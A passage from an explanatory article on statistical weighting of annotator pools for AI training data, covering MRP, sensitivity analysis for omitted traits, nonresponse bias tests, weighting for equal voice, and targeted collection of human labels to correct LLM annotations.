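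But MRP also left a large imbalance in the combination of education and decade of marriage, which raking corrected even though it wasn't set up to balance that combination. Analysts rarely notice such problems because MRP doesn't normally produce weights to inspect. Giordano and colleagues developed a way to calculate approximate weights for MRP, so analysts can run the same checks as for raking.

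MRP suits annotation because developers often collect only about three labels per item, as Eckman and colleagues point out in their course. Its multilevel model can use information from similar items, and the developer can train on the shares the model predicts. Like ordinary weighting, MRP can't correct bias within strata.

### Checking for omitted traits

No developer can record every trait that matters, but it is possible to ask how important an omitted one would have to be. Hartman and Huang compare the weights an analyst used with the ideal weights, which would also account for the omitted trait. Their formula for the resulting bias is:

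bias = ρ × √[Var(Y) × Var(w) × R² / (1 − R²)]

The developer can calculate Var(Y) and Var(w), the variances of the labels and the weights. The developer does not know R², the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual ones, or ρ, the correlation between that error and the labels. In the earlier example of a hidden strict attitude, where the developer weighted only on gender, R² is 0.53 and ρ is 0.36, which gives the correct bias of 6.7 points.

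The developer can try a range of values and see which would change a decision. Suppose the weighted share of "offensive" labels is 55%, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, and the forum hides comments that offend at least half of its users. The error in the weights would have to explain 25% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the labels to bring the true share down to 50%. Hartman and Huang call this 25% the robustness value. If the error explained only 6% of the variation in labels, about as much as the strongest demographic trait in D3CODE, it would have to explain 57% of the variation in the ideal weights to have the same effect.

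Hartman and Huang judge whether such a trait is plausible by leaving out each recorded trait in turn and seeing how far the estimate moves. They applied this to two polls from the 2020 American presidential election. In Michigan, an omitted trait would have had to be more than twice as strong as party identification to reverse Joe Biden's predicted lead. In North Carolina, where the poll put Donald Trump 0.4 points ahead, a trait less than a third as strong as party identification would have been enough to reverse the lead.

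Hartman and Huang warn that this comparison is only as informative as the recorded traits. It could easily mislead a developer who has recorded only age and gender. Both often predict labels weakly, and an omitted attitude could well predict them several times as strongly.

When the developer has asked annotators about an attitude but lacks a population figure, a simpler analysis is to assume a range of figures and recalculate the average for each. In the Michigan poll, Hartman and Huang varied the share of voters who followed the election very closely from 0% to 100%, and the estimate barely changed, so the missing figure didn't matter. It would matter a great deal for the strict attitude in the three-trait example, where the average rises by 4 points for every 10-point increase in the assumed share of strict people. If the developer could defend a range of 40% to 60%, the average would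 be uncertain by 4 points in either direction.

Sensitivity analysis shows how an omitted trait could affect the results, but the developer needs data from people who resemble the target population to find out whether such a trait exists. Lohr, Riddles and Morganstein (2016), in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, developed a test for surveys that have some information about everyone invited, including those who didn't respond. It compares the average for everyone invited with the weighted average for the respondents. A clear difference is evidence that some bias remains after weighting.

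A forum that invites a random sample of its users to annotate could, for example, weight the volunteers on age and then check whether they match everyone invited on how often they report other people's comments. The test variable should be related to the labels, and it must not be one of the weighting variables, because the weights force those to match. The volunteers are among the people invited, so the two groups' averages are correlated, and an ordinary test for separate groups would give the wrong margin of error. Lohr and colleagues derive the correct one.

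Developers who use a crowdworking platform have no list of invited people. They could instead pay a small representative sample to label some of the same items, and compare the sample's average label with the pool's weighted average. With 400 people in each group and one label per person, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the check would detect only large biases. Having everyone label 50 items would reduce the standard error to roughly 1.3 points. A match on these items would be reassuring but would not guarantee a match on others. Lohr and colleagues note that weighting removes the bias in every variable only if people within each stratum are equally likely to take part.

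### Weighting for equal voice

The discussion so far treats weighting as a way to make an average more accurate. Some people may instead want demographic weights because they think that if a chatbot will serve the whole public, women and men, or rich and poor, should have an equal say in how it behaves. On this view, a group's right to be counted doesn't depend on whether its members disagree with everyone else. An election that excluded half the voters would be unfair even if they would have voted the same way as the other half.

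The argument is strongest when annotators have some authority to decide on the public's behalf, which is one of the roles Coyne describes. There is also a practical argument, because developers reuse datasets for purposes they didn't foresee, and a trait that doesn't affect the current labels may affect later ones. If the pool is only mildly unbalanced, weighting also reduces precision only slightly.

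But weighting can only give more influence to the members of a group who took part; it can't add the views of those who didn't. A minority can also lose out in a representative pool, as in the Pell Grant example. Eckman and colleagues' course describes a similar case, in which a straight majority rates anti-gay tweets as safe, although they harm gay people. A developer who wants to know what gay people think has to make them the target population or report their judgements separately. *When the Majority is Wrong* takes a similar approach by predicting how members of the group that a statement targets would rate it.

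Equal voice is a legitimate reason to weight, particularly when weighting reduces precision only slightly. A developer who weights for this reason should say so and should not present the weights as evidence that the labels are less biased.

### When no trait qualifies

Sometimes no recorded trait predicts the labels, or no benchmark exists for the traits that do. One option then is to recruit more widely, as the project that produced Homan and colleagues' data did. In its first phase, 96 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, but the balance between the countries varied from one conversation to the next. The project then had 96 raters, 13 of whom had also taken part in the first phase, judge the same conversations again, with equal numbers from each country. This took another 33,000 ratings, far more than weighting would have needed. But unlike weighting, recruiting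 new annotators can bring in views that were missing from the pool, especially if they are recruited through a different channel.

Another option is to report results separately for each group. This avoids deciding how much each group should count, and it shows disagreement that an average would hide. But it needs enough labels from every group, and small groups often have too few.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, try to make better use of a limited budget of human labels. A language model first labels everything. The researchers then collect some human labels at random and train a second model to predict, from annotators' demographics, where the language model's errors are largest. They collect more of the remaining human labels from the groups with the largest predicted errors, and use the human labels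 to correct the language model's average for each group.

They tested this on POPQUORN ratings with GPT-5.2, for which people over 50 were the hardest group to predict. The table compares their method with choosing the human labels at random, averaged over 20 trials. Errors are in percentage points.

| | Politeness, random | Politeness, targeted | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, targeted |
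|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from people over 50 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error for people over 50 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Average error across age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Targeting made the estimates for people over 50 more accurate but raised the average error across age groups because the other groups supplied fewer labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the developer cares about the worst-served group. Both approaches did much better on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, whose average error was at least 14 points with every prompt the researchers tried.

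The remaining option is not to weight at all, which is sound when the pilot was large enough to show that weighting on any plausible trait would shift the average very little. If the pilot was small and the estimated shifts are uncertain, the unweighted average may still be the best available, but the developer has not shown that it is unbiased. In either case, someone with better population figures can apply weights later if the developer publishes a summary of the annotators' traits and, where privacy allows, keeps each person's labels and traits.
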